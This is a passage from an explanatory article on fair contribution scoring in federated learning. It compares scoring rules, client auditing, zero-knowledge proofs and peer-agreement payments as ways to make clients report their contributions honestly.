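A score based on cosine similarity changed significantly in 21 of 25 comparisons with federated averaging. Many of these changes were too small to matter for payments, but some were large enough. In one test, the labels got worse from client to client, from all correct at the first to completely random at the fifth. Under federated averaging, the first client received 21.5% of the total score and the fifth 17.3%. Under Krum, the first received 18.8% and the fifth 21.2%, so the client with random labels would have earned more than the one with correct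 labels.

GTG-Shapley scores rarely changed significantly, which Pejo and colleagues interpret as stability. However, the scores varied so much between repeated runs that the significance tests could easily have missed a real change. The scores were also a poor way to distinguish clients. The client with random labels received 19% to 20% of the total under all five rules, almost the same as an equal split.

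The much larger shifts that Geimer and his co-authors found were the most extreme cases among thousands of federations. Averages over ten runs would hide such cases. *FedRandom* argues that every rule's results are equally valid, so there is no clear way to choose the right one. If the server's operator can choose the rule after seeing the scores, it can favour a client without falsifying anything. The members should therefore agree on the rule before training begins.

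### Checking claims with less disclosure

A federation could audit only some reports. Suppose an audit reveals C's update for one round and always exposes a lie. If C gains $1,661 by lying and faces a 25% chance of an audit, a fine above $4,983 would make lying unprofitable on average. Kim and colleagues propose a method for choosing which clients to audit and prove that it achieves at least 63% of the best possible result for a given audit budget. They tested their wider framework in simulations and on FashionMNIST.

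Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid revealing the update at all. With such a proof, a client can convince the server that it did a calculation correctly without showing the data it used. Researchers have applied these proofs to several related tasks:

- Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025), in *ZKP-FedEval*, let clients prove that their loss is below a threshold without revealing the loss. They tested this with small networks on handwritten digits and smartphone sensor data.
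- Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, have clients prove the performance figures they report for their local models. The server uses these figures to select clients.
- *ZK-Value* (2026) proves scores for records in a data market, using an approximation of the nearest-neighbour Shapley value. On 12 datasets, creating a proof took seconds to minutes and checking it took less than 4.6 seconds.

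For Fair-Private, C would have to prove the accuracy of the models it tested and also that it built them from the same update it sent for secure aggregation. Otherwise, it could give a valid proof about a different update. Even then, the proof would not stop the inflation that Gao and colleagues studied, because the client in that case trains on synthetic data but calculates everything correctly.

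*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes a payment rule intended to ensure that no client can benefit from a false report, whatever the others do. Clients report their data distributions, and a planner decides how many records each should contribute. But the distributions that clients would have to disclose may themselves be sensitive.

The peer-agreement payments in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* do not depend on self-reported scores. With two equally common labels, clients that are wrong with probability α, and a share λ of clients that reverse their answers, an honest client expects to earn

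(1 − 2λ) × [1/2 − 2α(1 − α)]

per question. In the earlier example with 10% errors, the payment of 0.32 falls to 0.16 if a quarter of the clients reverse their answers, and to zero if half do. Honesty pays only if most clients are honest.

If there is no public dataset, the method compares whether each client's update raises or lowers each parameter. The method gave a low-quality client a smaller reward in a circuit-board inspection system with five clients and 672 images. In tests on fine-tuning language models for general use, finance, medicine and programming, honest clients earned the most, free-riders almost nothing, and clients that reversed their updates earned negative rewards.

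These comparisons still require each client to disclose the direction of every change in its update. This reveals less than the full update and probably makes gradient inversion harder, but it does not guarantee privacy.
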